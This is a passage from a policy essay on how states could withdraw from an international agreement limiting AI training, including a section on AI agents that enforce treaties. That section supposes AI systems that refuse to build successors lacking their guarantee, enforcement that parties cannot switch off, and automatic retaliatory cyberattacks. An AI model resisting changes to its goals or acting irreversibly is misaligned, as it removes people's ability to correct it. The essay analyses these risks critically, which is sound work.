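Dismantling also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do work that now takes about 3,900. The research restrictions they propose are meant to prevent this, but would no longer bind a state that had left.

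A departing state would give up less under continued inspections, because it could keep its data centres as long as others could watch them. But Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites while still a member of the NPT, and a former member would have even less reason to admit them. Suppliers could help by selling chips only to countries that agreed to inspections that would continue after withdrawal, a condition the Security Council has urged for nuclear exports. This could work because a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, but only until the departing state learned to make its own chips.

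Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for the first phase. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the first phase by two years or end the agreement. Finke recognises that companies expecting the agreement to lapse might prepare for larger training runs, and that the deadline would attract lobbying.

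Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration because five years may be too short to learn how to make ASI safe. They would lift the restrictions only when the danger had passed, and suggest that safety researchers might first need years of success. The choice between an unlimited term and a five-year one depends partly on whether it would be worse to keep a needless limit or to let a necessary one lapse. Letting a majority renew the agreement, as in the NPT's 1995 extension, would make a lapse less likely, but the majority couldn't force a power that leaves to keep observing the limits.

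An escape clause would suit an AI agreement little better than it suits arms control, because a model trained during a one-month suspension still exists afterwards. A body that approves exemptions could limit the damage by allowing a single training run in a monitored data centre, for example for medical research. It would also have to watch for manipulation. Finke warns that someone might deliberately cause AI accidents to prevent members from relaxing the limits. A government could also exaggerate an emergency to win an exemption.

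If an agreement made some obligations easier to leave than others, it would have to say so explicitly, since the Vienna Convention normally lets a state leave only the whole treaty. A member might be able to stop sharing AI's economic benefits on three months' notice, but have to dismantle its large clusters before leaving the training limits. Drafters would have to be careful about which obligations they treated as minor. The African human rights court, for example, depended on an optional declaration for nearly all its cases. If a member could drop inspections and keep only its promise to limit training, that promise would be worth much less.

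Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone. The same rule in an AI agreement would make leaving less attractive to a government that hoped to race ahead while its rivals stayed bound. It would also turn a single departure into the general race that Scher and colleagues fear.

### If AI enforces the agreement

These designs leave enforcement mainly to people, who may hesitate or fail. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that governments use AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If this worked, governments could trust one another's AI with fewer intrusive inspections, and some promises could become "nearly irrevocable". Maas and Olasunkanmi think current AI is too unreliable for this, and leave open how such a treaty should handle withdrawal.

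If AI agents were built to follow a treaty's limits, withdrawal would be a technical problem as well as a legal one, because somebody would have to tell the agents that the treaty no longer applied. If a government could do this alone, building the limits into its agents would add little to its promise to comply. If it needed the other members' approval, they could keep its agents bound after it had lawfully left. The agents could instead follow the withdrawal clause and drop the limits when the notice period ended, but they would need a way to decide whether a notice was valid. Governments never settled that question for North Korea's notice of withdrawal from the NPT.

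A more serious worry is that nobody could undo the agreement. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI might enforce an agreement indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret" it. The parties' legal right to end a treaty by common consent would be useless if they could not stop the AI from enforcing it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill counts institutions enforced by human-level AI among the developments that could shape the future for an extremely long time. His Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that he is not very confident this will happen. The danger is hard to assess because nobody has built such an institution.

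*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a way for a promise to outlast the AI that first carried it out. If the United States wanted to assure other countries that its AI would never help to override their sovereignty, each AI system could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor gave the same guarantee. The paper notes that this would suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for safety. The same method could preserve a badly chosen or malicious rule.

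Even without permanent lock-in, AI could make a bad rule harder to change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement could obstruct legal reform, and that companies or authoritarian governments could gain power by controlling the agents that enforce the law. International organisations have sometimes benefited from imperfect enforcement. The Soviet bloc's governments, for example, walked out of the World Health Organization and returned some years later. If AI agents had controlled their contributions and health data, they might have been unable to leave.

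Automatic enforcement could also make disputes more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI can leave no recourse when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a member might program its AI to launch cyberattacks on any country that gave notice of withdrawal. The threat might deter countries from leaving, but if one gave notice anyway, perhaps only to force a negotiation, there might be no way to call off the attack.

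Negotiators could reduce these risks by giving the enforcement agents authority that expires unless members renew it, and by letting members jointly switch the agents off. They would still have to decide how many governments must agree to a shutdown. If one were enough, any member could escape enforcement at will, but if all had to agree, a single government could keep a harmful rule in force.
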